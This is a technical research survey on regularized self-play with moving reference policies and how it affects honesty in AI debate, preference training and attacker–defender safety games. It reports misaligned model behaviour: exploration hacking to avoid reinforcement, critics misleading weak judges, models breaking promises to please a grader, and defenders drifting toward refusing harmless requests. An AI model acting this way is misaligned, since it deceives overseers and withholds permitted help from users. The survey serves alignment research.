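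Training large models to convergence takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues studied the mechanism in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies were equally good. Reinforcement learning found one close to the original policy, but not the closest, since supervised training on labels chosen to minimize divergence from the original preserved even more of the network's prior knowledge. The researchers attribute reinforcement learning's closeness to the original policy to training on the model's own outputs, which reweights answers the model already gives instead of pulling it toward outside examples.

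These experiments suggest that an honest starting model can keep breaking ties without any penalty. But the rewards came from checking whether the model had succeeded, and there was no opponent, so the results are little evidence of what would happen with a judge who consistently prefers some false answers. With such a judge, the sum of advantages would matter more than the starting point.

### A weak opponent at the start

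The closest-equilibrium theorem can fail when no equilibrium uses every action, and this failure can reduce honesty even if honest and dishonest answers end up earning the same payoff. In one example, a debater either answers honestly or lies, and an opponent either checks the answer or lets it pass. If the opponent checks, the debater earns 0 either way. If the opponent lets the answer pass, an honest answer earns the debater 0.2 and a lie earns 1.2. The opponent's payoff is always the negative of the debater's.

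Checking is always better for the opponent, so the opponent always checks at equilibrium. The debater then earns 0 whether or not it is honest, so any level of honesty is an equilibrium. If the starting reference is honest 99% of the time, the debater is also honest 99% of the time at the closest equilibrium.

Now suppose that the opponent's starting reference checks only half the time. With τ = 0.2, solving each stage exactly gives these results.

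| Reference after | Debater is honest | Opponent lets answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Stage 1 | 96.8% | 23.8% |
| Stage 2 | 95.2% | 8.3% |
| Stage 3 | 94.6% | 2.5% |
| Stage 4 | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| Limit | 94.3% | 0% |

The loss follows from the log-odds rule. In each stage, lying has an advantage equal to the probability that the opponent lets the answer pass. These probabilities sum to about 0.356 over all stages, and dividing by 0.2 gives a total drop of 1.78 in the log-odds of honesty, from 4.60 to 2.81. Once the opponent always checks, neither lying nor honesty has an advantage, so the log-odds do not recover.

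The G in the proof is no longer zero. It equals the rate at which the opponent lets answers pass, multiplied by 1.2 − h, where h is the debater's honesty in the equilibrium being considered. G is six times as large for the equilibrium where the debater always lies as for the one where the debater never lies. The reference therefore approaches the dishonest equilibria faster while the opponent is lax.

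When the reference moves, raising τ to protect the debater's honesty reduces it further. At τ = 1, honesty converges to about 89% instead of 94%. With a fixed reference, the same change raises honesty from 96.8% to 98.4%. The results differ because the stronger penalty also keeps the opponent close to a lax reference for more stages, while the debater profits from lying.

The opponent's starting point matters as much as the debater's. If the opponent's reference had checked 99% of the time, the debater's honesty would have ended at 99.0%. This suggests that a debate model that starts out answering honestly but criticizing poorly could lose some of its honesty before its criticism improves. Whether it regains that honesty depends on whether a lie loses points against a good critic or only gains none. In the earlier lying game, a lie that the opponent challenged lost the debater a point, and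 honesty recovered after the first stage.

Play in that game also did not reach the closest equilibrium, though this did no harm. The opponent's rate of challenging settled at about 65%, compared with 50% at that equilibrium.

This kind of failure happens only in games. Müller and colleagues show that when the payoffs are fixed, unpenalized learning always ends at the best solution closest to the start, even if no best solution uses every action. With fixed payoffs, two answers that tie at the end have tied all along, but in a game they may tie only once the opponent has stopped making mistakes, and the outcome depends on which answer gained more from those mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover every preference game. Real language models are unlikely to satisfy its assumption, so the theorem is a better guide to what happens among good answers, after the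 bad ones have disappeared, than to a whole training run.

### Answers with zero probability

An action that has zero probability in the starting reference keeps zero probability in every stage, because the exponential formula can't raise a probability from zero. The same is true of magnetic mirror descent, whose update multiplies a power of the current policy by a power of the magnet.

A zero probability of lying is thus the only part of an honest reference that survives any number of stages with a biased judge. In the two-debater game with p at 0.45, debaters whose reference never lies will never learn to lie. They converge to the equilibrium of a smaller game in which lying is impossible. They remain exploitable in the original game because an opponent who lied would beat them 55% of the time.

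Zeros can also rule out the correct answer to a question. If the starting model never gives that answer, training by these methods will never produce it, even with a perfect judge. When people can't check the answer, a developer may not know whether the reference's zeros rule out false answers or the correct one.

Language models rarely give a word a probability of exactly zero, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities gives every possible word some chance. Some sampling methods do impose zeros by discarding unlikely words before choosing the next one. Otherwise, a lie may start out extremely rare but still possible, and under the log-odds rule that rarity offers little protection. If an honest answer has a probability close to 1 and a lie has a probability of one in a million, a judge who prefers the lie by five percentage points makes the two equally likely after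 about 55 stages at τ = 0.2.

That calculation assumes exact payoffs for every answer. A model that learns from its own samples gets direct feedback only on the answers it produces. If it generates 100,000 answers to the question in each stage, a one-in-a-million lie has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first stage. Rare lies may therefore stay rare for longer than the rule predicts. But a neural network can raise the probability of an answer it has never produced if training rewards similar answers to other questions.

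## Whether trained oversight games reward honesty

If the reference policy is repeatedly replaced, whether honesty earns a higher payoff than dishonesty eventually matters more than how honest the starting model was. Theorists have worked out much of what a debate game would need for honesty to win. Few experiments have trained language models in such games, and their results are mixed.

### What a safety case built on debate has to show

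A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of one, which UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) also published as an online post, concerns a system that does AI research inside the company that built it. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
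2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays within ε during deployment, because debate training continues throughout.
4. A system that errs this rarely can't cause unacceptable harm.

None of these claims depends on an honest reference policy. Training starts from an ordinary pretrained language model, and the developer relies on the game to make the model honest.

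Because the equilibrium is only approximate, the second claim requires honesty to win by a clear margin. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than some small amount by deviating. In the earlier game, two debaters each argue honestly or lie, and the judge picks the honest side with probability p. A debater who lies a fraction f of the time could gain f·(p − 0.5) by always being honest. If training stops once no debater can raise its win rate by more than one percentage point, the debaters may still lie 4% of the time when p is 0.75, 20% of the time when p is 0.55, and every time when p is 0.51.

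The first claim also has a gap. When rewards stop rising, that suggests a local equilibrium, where small changes to a policy bring no gain. The developer must still argue that no very different policy would do better. UK AISI cites a result that equilibria of certain games can be computed quickly when a table can hold every decision, but notes that debate between language models is not such a game. Most convergence proofs for moving references are also limited to games that fit in a table.

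UK AISI's main worry here is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. A critic might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. A lie that only this counterargument could expose would then keep winning, much as if the starting reference had given the counterargument zero probability. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back. As in other large games, the fall gives only a lower bound on the frozen debater's exploitability, because the second debater may also fail to find the winning reply. UK AISI describes this and several other ideas but says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

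The argument for the second claim compares debate with M, an imaginary procedure that would take far too much computation to run. M would work through every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge every branch. A real debate follows only one branch, but if the debaters play well, its outcome should match M's, much as a single game of Go is evidence of who the stronger player is. The developer must show that debate reproduces M and that M's answers are mostly true.

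Obfuscated arguments threaten the first of these steps. They contain a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available, so a dishonest debater can win with them under older debate rules. UK AISI hopes that prover–estimator debate avoids the problem. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, an estimator gives each one a probability of being true, and the prover picks a subclaim to pursue further. The protocol works only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer much. This condition fails, for example, when a conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims to be true, because lowering each one's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's to 37%. In such cases the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

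### Random and systematic mistakes by the judge

For M's answers to be true, the people whose judgments the system simulates must be reliable. UK AISI distinguishes random mistakes from systematic ones and expects the random ones to cancel out over training, though a moving reference accumulates them when honest and dishonest answers tie. The developer then needs to bound how far human judgment systematically departs from the truth and how far the simulation systematically departs from human judgment. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence for the first bound, though people may judge mathematics better than they judge research strategy. UK AISI doesn't say how small the systematic error must be.

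With a moving reference, the log-odds rule suggests that the outcome depends on the share of questions on which the judge leans the wrong way, and hardly at all on how far the judge leans. A judge who favors the truth by two percentage points on every question would be safe. A judge who favors it by 40 points on 97% of questions and leans slightly the other way on the rest would score far better on an ordinary accuracy test, but would produce errors on the remaining 3%, assuming that debaters learn each type of question separately.

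UK AISI says that with a bad reward function, more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes, which is its most important point for exact convergence. It concludes overall that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques", but gives reasons for hope. The sketch leaves out questions that depend on value judgments, where people's biases are probably worse, and future rules might let debaters block claims on which judges are known to be unreliable. The sketch also tolerates occasional errors, because serious sabotage of research would take many bad actions and a checking process would examine each finished paper.

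### When many answers earn the same reward

That tolerance for occasional errors assumes that the remaining answers are harmless, which *Unexploitable search* disputes. If ten experiments are equally worth recommending, a misaligned model can recommend whichever one serves a hidden aim, and do so across thousands of requests without making a mistake. The reward neither favors nor penalizes honesty in the narrow sense, because all ten recommendations are true and earn the same reward.

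The proposed remedy is another zero-sum game. Bob chooses a classifier that labels some answers "evil", and Alice gives an answer without seeing the classifier. Alice wins if the classifier passes her answer. Bob wins if it flags her answer and he can produce one that passes and scores about as well.

Bob does best with a classifier that passes only one good answer. With ten equally good answers, he picks the one to pass at random, and Alice wins a tenth of the time. If she favored some answers, Bob could pass one she rarely gives, and she would win less often. So at equilibrium she chooses uniformly among the ten. The proposal then assumes that every bad answer has a good neighbor with a similar score, so at least half of Alice's answers are good.

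A guarantee of one half is poor if the model started out honest. If 99% of the model's recommendations were good at the start, an exact moving reference would let it keep that share, whereas uniform randomization could reduce it to half. A commenter similarly objected that Bob could use classifiers that flag good answers and pass bad ones, which would push a well-behaved Alice toward bad answers half the time. A co-author of the proposal replied that against a benign Alice, Bob would mostly use classifiers unrelated to safety, because there are so many more of them. The co-author also stressed the weaker goal of stopping Alice from coordinating her choices across many requests. If that goal is enough, some bad answers are tolerable as long as they don't all serve the same aim.

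The other option is to use the reference to choose among the tied answers. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) does this in small games with families of equilibria, using both fixed references and moving ones that start at the desired equilibrium. The developer has to know what the desired equilibrium looks like, which is easier in a small game than in research advice.

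### A proposer, a critic and a weak judge

Most earlier published experiments with debating language models used debaters that were either untrained or assigned a side to argue. Experiments with assigned sides can test whether training improves arguments, but not whether a debater would choose to defend the truth.

In 2026, a research team trained debaters that could choose their own answers. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and another copy criticized it. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether the solution was valid. The proposer was trained to get the solution accepted, and the critic to get it rejected. In one version the critic spoke once, and in a longer version the proposer then replied and the critic responded again. Each training step used 512 debates.

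The team compared debate with two ways of training the proposer alone. One rewarded it for matching the answer key, which the team expected to produce the highest accuracy. The other rewarded it for persuading the judge with no critic present, which they expected to produce the lowest. With the weak judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose under every method, and both versions of debate ended between these two baselines. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, all the methods performed about equally well, probably because that judge could already recognize nearly all correct solutions.

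The critic's behavior was much less encouraging. In the longer version with the weak judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it called the solution correct in its first turn, then denounced it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same behavior developed more slowly with the stronger judge.

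The game favored correct answers from the proposer but penalized an honest critic, who had to concede and lose whenever the solution was correct. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by letting both debaters give the same answer, but here the critic gains only when the solution is rejected.

The proposer could keep improving as the judge got worse because only the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions affected its training. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to accept only 10% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones. A correct solution still wins seven percentage points more often than a wrong one. This advantage would disappear if the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything.

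This is encouraging for anyone who plans to use only the proposer's answers, but the evidence is limited. The curves come from one training run per condition, and the team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. The prompts also told the debaters to seek the truth, and the team has not tested how much that instruction contributed. Accuracy in mathematics is also an imperfect measure of honesty, since a model can give a wrong answer that it believes. Early results from a related project suggest that a frozen critic may work better than a trained one in similar settings. If so, little of the gain would come from the two players approaching equilibrium.

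Kenton and colleagues report that their debate training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored), though they too had to stop critics from exploiting the judge. Possible fixes for the harsh critics include a large penalty when the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious, and simultaneous closing statements. Each changes the game and therefore its equilibrium. It is not yet known whether a few such changes are enough or whether critics will keep finding new ways to mislead the judge.

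### Provers and estimators that hardly learned

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover–estimator debate itself, using questions with known answers about passages several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a candidate answer was correct. The prover and estimator began as copies of a one-billion-parameter language model. At the end of each debate, a stronger commercial model checked the last subclaim.

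The estimator learned from those checks to give accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning trained the prover to find subclaims the estimator got wrong and to reach correct final answers, with a KL penalty for diverging from its fixed starting model. According to the abstract, the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator or carry no information.

The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, so its policy had hardly changed. Its average reward stayed mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no upward trend. In a sample debate from a larger model after training, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near one half throughout. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

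We can't tell whether the game favors honesty from a prover that has barely moved from its reference. Training ran for up to 100 iterations and updated the prover only once every five, so it got at most 20 updates. Versions with three and eight billion parameters trained for longer, but their rewards also stayed near zero, and the largest took four days to run 120 iterations. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based learning. They also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards as limitations, any of which could explain the failure.

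Their experiment counts against the assumption that a well-designed game is enough for training to succeed. The proofs for moving references assume that a learner can solve a single penalized stage. If the rewards are too noisy for the learner to make progress in the first stage, replacing the reference won't help.

### Safety games in which refusing always wins

Developers also use self-play to make models resist harmful requests. An attacker writes prompts to elicit a harmful answer, a defender responds, and a judge scores the response. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt is safe. *MAGIC* (2026) proves a similar result for equilibria in which the defender responds optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

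The second proof assumes that the defender can always refuse and that refusing counts as safe. An optimal response scores at least as well as a refusal, so it must be safe too. This conclusion also holds for a defender that refuses every request, including harmless ones such as a request for a recipe.

In some of these games, refusing everything is an equilibrium. The judge in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives a score from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker's reward is the score minus one, divided by four, and the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's. A defender that always refuses gets the maximum reward and the attacker gets zero whatever it writes, so neither can gain by deviating. If the judge also gives harmless, helpful answers a score of 1, then giving such answers is an equilibrium too, and the safety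 reward alone doesn't favor either strategy.

A fallible judge would break this tie in favor of refusing. If it mistakes 2% of helpful answers to harmless questions for complete safety failures, refusing has an advantage of 0.02. With a moving reference and τ = 0.2, a defender that starts out answering 95% of harmless questions would then refuse half of them after about 30 stages. A test of truthfulness might miss this change, because a refusal contains no lie.

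To remove the bad equilibrium, the 2025 paper changes the game by adding reward terms and training data meant to keep conversations useful. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a study of attacks spread over several harmless-looking messages, found that self-play made defenders refuse more harmless requests in several settings.

Training may not reach an equilibrium of either kind. *DACE* (2026) describes attackers that settle on a few successful tricks while defenders forget how to resist older ones, much as Irving and colleagues feared that honest debaters would forget how to expose lies. Its remedy is to reward attackers for variety and keep showing defenders old attacks. The experiments provide useful evidence about self-play but little about honesty, because a defender can win without answering any question.

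### Learning what the grader wants

A model that behaves honestly throughout training may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned only that its grader rewards honesty. These are hard to tell apart as long as the grader judges correctly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one test, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and company leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

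| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. The later checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any invented documents. In a broader set of 14 coding evaluations, the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users or company leaders in these evaluations.

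The results show that the later model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. They don't establish whether the original training rewarded or penalized honesty, and the experiment wasn't a debate. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking.

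One explanation for the trend starts with the way a trait spreads. Let z(a) be 1 if answer a has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. Under the replicator dynamics, the average of z changes at the rate

Σₐ π(a) · z(a) · [ Q(a) − Σ_b π(b)·Q(b) ] = Cov(z, Q)

This is the covariance between having the trait and getting a high payoff, the core of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait can spread without raising the payoff itself, as long as it tends to occur in answers that do well for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait positively correlated with quality became more common, and a negatively correlated one became rarer.

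Training could raise or lower honesty even with a judge who is indifferent to it. Suppose a model is honest 90% of the time, and the judge rewards only confidence. If 40% of the honest answers and 70% of the dishonest ones are confident, training until every answer is confident lowers honesty to 84%. If those two percentages are swapped, honesty rises to 94%. A developer could estimate the covariance between honesty and reward from the starting model's debates before training, though it would change as the debaters learned.

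Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can find and remove the causes of misaligned traits. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favors reasoning about reward, and finds that more varied training makes this more likely. With enough variety, such reasoning can dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This makes sense because a habit that helps with one type of task earns reward only on that type, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them.

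Honesty can also be a general habit, so variety doesn't automatically work against it. A debater that tracks the judge does as well as an honest one on questions where the judge is right, and better only where the judge is wrong. Suppose that on 3% of questions the judge picks the honest side 45% of the time, and that training can only make the model more or less likely to track the judge on all questions. Tracking the judge then gives an average advantage of 0.0015. If 1% of the model's policy starts out tracking the judge, a moving reference with τ = 0.2 needs about 610 stages to raise that share to half. If the debaters could instead learn to lie on only those 3% of questions, it would take about 18 stages. The experiments on debate have not measured how broadly models generalize, which may therefore matter as much as how often the judge is wrong.

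Højmark and colleagues also report a hopeful result: the later checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. UK AISI's plan relies on models responding to reward in this way. UK AISI argues that developers need not look separately for hidden motives if training gives good grounds to believe that a model isn't passing up reward, and if the reward mostly favors the truth. Debate would continue during deployment, so the model would keep facing a judge. Højmark and colleagues worry about settings where the grader is absent or flawed, because a model that cares only about its grader then has no reason to do what its developers intended.

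## Language models trained with a moving reference

Researchers have trained language models with moving references in a simpler game than debate. Two models answer the same prompt, and a preference model gives the probability that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. The preference model is usually a language model trained on people's comparisons. The first player's payoff is that probability, and the second player's is one minus that probability. In practice, one model plays both sides.

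In the preference game, as in debate, an answer that the judge wrongly favors will win. But the players, unlike debaters, can't point out what is wrong with each other's answers, so the game has no way to correct the judge.

### Why preferences make a game

Most preference training learns a score for every answer and then trains the model to produce answers that score well. Scores can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Munos and colleagues point out that a group can have such preferences even when each member's own ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

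Liu and colleagues tested several training methods on a small cycle of this kind. B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. At the only equilibrium, a model answers A and C with probability 4/11 each and B with probability 3/11. All the methods started from 20% A, 50% B and 30% C. Repeated rounds of direct preference optimization cycled without converging, as did two related methods with no lasting penalty for moving away from the starting policy. INPO, which keeps a fixed reference, converged to a policy other than the equilibrium. COMAL, which replaced the reference after every 25 updates, reached the equilibrium.

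The log-odds formula puts INPO's regularized equilibrium at about 27.5% A, 28% B and 44.5% C when τ = 0.1, the paper's setting. An opponent that always answered C would beat this policy 53% of the time, so in this game exact convergence would raise the policy's win rate against the best possible opponent by three percentage points, from 47% to 50%.

### A fixed reference and a blended opponent

Munos and colleagues keep the starting model as the reference throughout training and give two reasons for using a reference. The preference model may be more accurate on answers like the reference's, for instance because the reference produced its training data. A developer may also need the trained model to stay close to a known safe policy. Both are reasons for caution about moving an honest reference. If the reference moves while the preference model stays frozen, the preference model has to score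 answers that are less and less like those it was trained on.

Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, also uses the reference to construct the opponent, which is a geometric average of the current policy and the reference. They proved that after T updates, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). At τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates.

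Munos and colleagues tried the idea on a summarization task and used a larger language model, PaLM 2, to compare the results. Every version was penalized for moving away from the starting model, but the starting model's share in the opponent varied. With a share of 12.5%, the trained model won 60% of its comparisons with a model trained on scores in the usual way. Pure self-play, with a share of zero, won 49%, and training against the starting model alone won 15%. They did not tune the methods carefully, and they present the experiment as an illustration. The results suggest that a starting model can be useful as a reference even if it is a poor opponent.

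### Replacing the reference after every round

Wang and colleagues' method, Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), periodically replaces the reference with the current model. Their main experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open model that they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They split prompts from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-Harmless, equally among three rounds of self-play. A separate cost model, not used in training, rated how harmful the answers were, with lower scores for safer answers. GPT-4o also compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

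| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o preferred it to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | |
| After round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% |
| After round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% |
| After round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% |
| Same prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% |

The model kept improving after each replacement, including according to two judges that weren't used to train it. But more than half of the gain on PKU-SafeRLHF came in the first round, when the reference was still the starting model. The last row tests self-play as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of the reference.

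Wang and colleagues also ran a version with a fixed reference, which did clearly worse. They attribute this to the bias of the regularized equilibrium. A simpler explanation is that replacing the reference weakens the penalty. When one answer has a constant advantage, three stages at a given τ produce the same policy as a single fixed reference at τ/3. To show that moving the reference helps for any other reason, an experiment would have to compare it with a fixed reference with a weaker penalty.

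A second experiment on general ability used the larger Llama-3-8B and ran for four rounds. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95, and three quarters of that small gain came in the first round. Its score on one of the six, a multistep reasoning test called MUSR, fell from 42.32 to 40.87.

A variant of MPO puts the penalty in the reward, as regularized Nash dynamics does. The two forms are equivalent in theory, but the variant improved much less than the main method over three rounds and finished only slightly ahead of training without self-play. The comparison is confounded because Wang and colleagues set the penalty's nominal strength to 0.02 in the variant and 0.2 in the main method. Still, the form of the penalty may matter when adapting DeepNash's recipe to language models.

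### A longer run with one replacement

In COMAL's main experiment, which ran for longer, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on about 60,000 instructions, split into six parts, with one part per iteration. In each iteration, the model wrote five answers to each instruction, the preference model compared them in pairs, and the best and worst answers became a training example. The longest runs lasted 42 iterations, or seven passes through the instructions.

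For the first two passes, COMAL was identical to INPO with a weak penalty. Progress then stalled, and Liu and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model. They compared COMAL with two INPO runs that kept the original reference, one with a weak penalty and one with a penalty five times as strong.

| COMAL's win rate against | Best version of each model | Final version of each model |
|---|---|---|
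| Starting model | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| INPO, weak penalty | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| INPO, strong penalty | 55.2% | 58.4% |

The test used the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, so the 51.3% could easily be due to chance. COMAL's advantage was clearer in later passes. Both INPO runs got worse after the fifth pass, while COMAL improved until the sixth and lost little afterward. A developer who saved the best version of each model would gain much less from replacing the reference than one who used the last version.

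It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the replacement itself, because Liu and colleagues raised the penalty fivefold at the same time, to make training more stable. Their comparison does not include a run that kept the old reference but had the penalty raised halfway through.

Their penalties were extremely weak in any case, with settings that imply a τ of about 0.0007 before the replacement and 0.0033 after it. Suppose the preference model wrongly favors one answer over another by one percentage point. At the regularized equilibrium, the odds of the favored answer would be more than three million times their value under the reference with the weaker penalty, and 20 times with the stronger one. Even a fixed reference would hardly protect honesty against a mistaken preference model with penalties this weak if training ran to convergence, so whatever protection these models had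 came mostly from stopping early.

Liu and colleagues deliberately used the same preference model for training and for deciding the winners, to test how well each method optimizes a given preference model. COMAL did well by that standard. But the evaluation could not have revealed flaws in the preference model, because if COMAL had learned to exploit one, its win rate would also have gone up.

### Whether a replaced reference still regularizes

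In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about fixed references. They started from SPPO, a self-play method that takes a step from the latest policy in every round and has no penalty for moving away from the original model. They added such a penalty and changed nothing else. Their preference model had only 0.4 billion parameters, so it was likely to make mistakes.

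Without a penalty, Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 24.8% after one round of training to 28.5% after three. Continuing to nine rounds brought no further improvement. With a KL penalty toward the original model, the win rate after three rounds was 34.2%. Adding a second penalty, based on the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, raised this to 35.4%. The best penalties also helped two other models, though the gain for Gemma-2B was only 1.3 percentage points.

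Tang and colleagues suspect that the original model helped by limiting the damage from the preference model's errors. A developer wants the same protection from an honest reference. They also found that the KL penalty kept answers more varied. In a small artificial example, unpenalized self-play settled on one answer even though several were equally good.

They classify MPO as a relative of the unpenalized methods. Because MPO keeps replacing its reference, they argue, it in effect follows multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that takes repeated steps from the latest policy and can cycle. This seems right for MPO as Wang and colleagues ran it, though not for moving references in general. The convergence proof assumes that both players adapt to each other within a stage. To save memory, the practical version of MPO uses one frozen model as both the reference and the opponent for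 a whole stage. The exact solution of such a stage is

π(a) ∝ μ(a) · exp( Q_μ(a)/τ )

where Q_μ(a) is the payoff of answer a against the old policy μ. This is a single step of multiplicative weights.

Whether the opponent adapts or stays frozen matters when preferences form a cycle. In the three-answer game of Liu and colleagues with τ = 0.1, a stage divides the distance to a nearby equilibrium by about 2.3 if both players adapt, but multiplies it by the same factor if the opponent is frozen. COMAL avoids this problem because its opponent is the current model, which changes at every iteration. MPO improved over three rounds, but this is little evidence that it would converge to an equilibrium if training continued.

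These experiments don't settle whether a fixed reference is better. MPO and COMAL did better when the reference moved, and SPPO did better with an added penalty toward a fixed one. The penalty should presumably be weaker when the starting model writes poor answers and has more room to improve, and stronger when the preference model is unreliable. Tang and colleagues varied both models, but none of the three studies compared fixed and moving references across such variations.

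### Two penalties at once

Tiapkin and colleagues use a fixed and a moving reference together in Nash Prox. One penalty pulls the trained model toward the original model throughout training, and a second pulls it toward a target model whose parameters are a running average of the trained model's parameters. In an artificial preference game, they made the second penalty ten times as strong as the first. Together, the two act like a single penalty toward a geometric average of the original and target models, with a weight of 1/11 on the original.

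Only the second penalty disappears at convergence, so Nash Prox keeps both the original reference and its bias, whereas COMAL gives up both.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with a small preference model and had a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, judge the results. Nash Prox beat the starting model 94% of the time. It also won 56% of comparisons with Online IPO, which penalizes departure from the original model but, unlike Nash Prox, not from a moving reference. The margin of error was under two percentage points. This is the cleanest evidence so far that a moving reference can help a language model, because the methods differed mainly in that second penalty and an outside judge picked the winners. However, the experiment tested the moving reference only in combination with a fixed one.

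Averaging past models can also help when the reference stays fixed. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender with a method called AdvGame. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests so that the defender will mistake one kind for the other. The defender tries to help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones toward safe information. The two are separate models, each penalized for moving away from its own fixed starting point. Running averages of the two models generate the prompts and answers used for training, an idea Paulus and colleagues took from Nash-MD.

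Removing the averages made the defender much less safe. Precomputed attacks from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded against a defender based on Qwen2.5-7B 4.7% of the time with averaging and 19.9% without it, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. On a second set of attacks, the rates were 8.5% with averaging and 49.5% without. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own latest outputs overfits to recent changes. A trailing magnet may help stabilize learning for a similar reason, but in AdvGame the averaged model only generates data and never replaces the reference.

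AdvGame also shows that a fixed reference can fail to prevent a side effect of training. A defender based on Llama 3.1 complied with 98.8% of harmless requests in one test before training and 69.9% afterward, although it complied slightly more often in another test. The drop occurred even though training penalized moving away from the helpful starting model and the game explicitly rewarded helpfulness.

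### Reasoning models and training without an opponent

Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. DeepSeek reportedly replaced the reference periodically while training its reasoning model R1, and NVIDIA reportedly reset it in ProRL, a method for long training runs. The theory of moving references in games gives little reason to move the reference here, because an answer's payoff doesn't depend on an opponent and there is no cycle to stop.

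Replacing the reference in such training mainly weakens the penalty, which lets the model move further from where it started. Removing the penalty altogether lets it move further still. Tang and colleagues write that most existing self-play methods have no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

How much this endangers honesty depends on what the checker examines. A program that compares a final number with an answer key won't reward a wrong number, but it gives the same reward whether the model explains how it found the answer or makes up a plausible derivation. As with other ties, the starting model's preference for faithful explanations can drift with sampling noise, and it will fall if invented explanations accompany correct answers more often than faithful ones do.

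### What the experiments measured

The experiments mostly measured whether a judge liked the answers, and they differ in how independent that judge was.

| Method | Reference | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Fixed | Preferences of a larger model |
| MPO | Replaced after each round | Separate cost model, GPT-4o and benchmarks |
| COMAL | Replaced after two passes | Preferences of the model used in training |
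| Nash Prox | Fixed, plus a trailing target | Preferences of a larger model |
| RSPO | Fixed | Chat benchmarks and a separate reward model |
| AdvGame | Fixed | Attack success, compliance and benchmarks |

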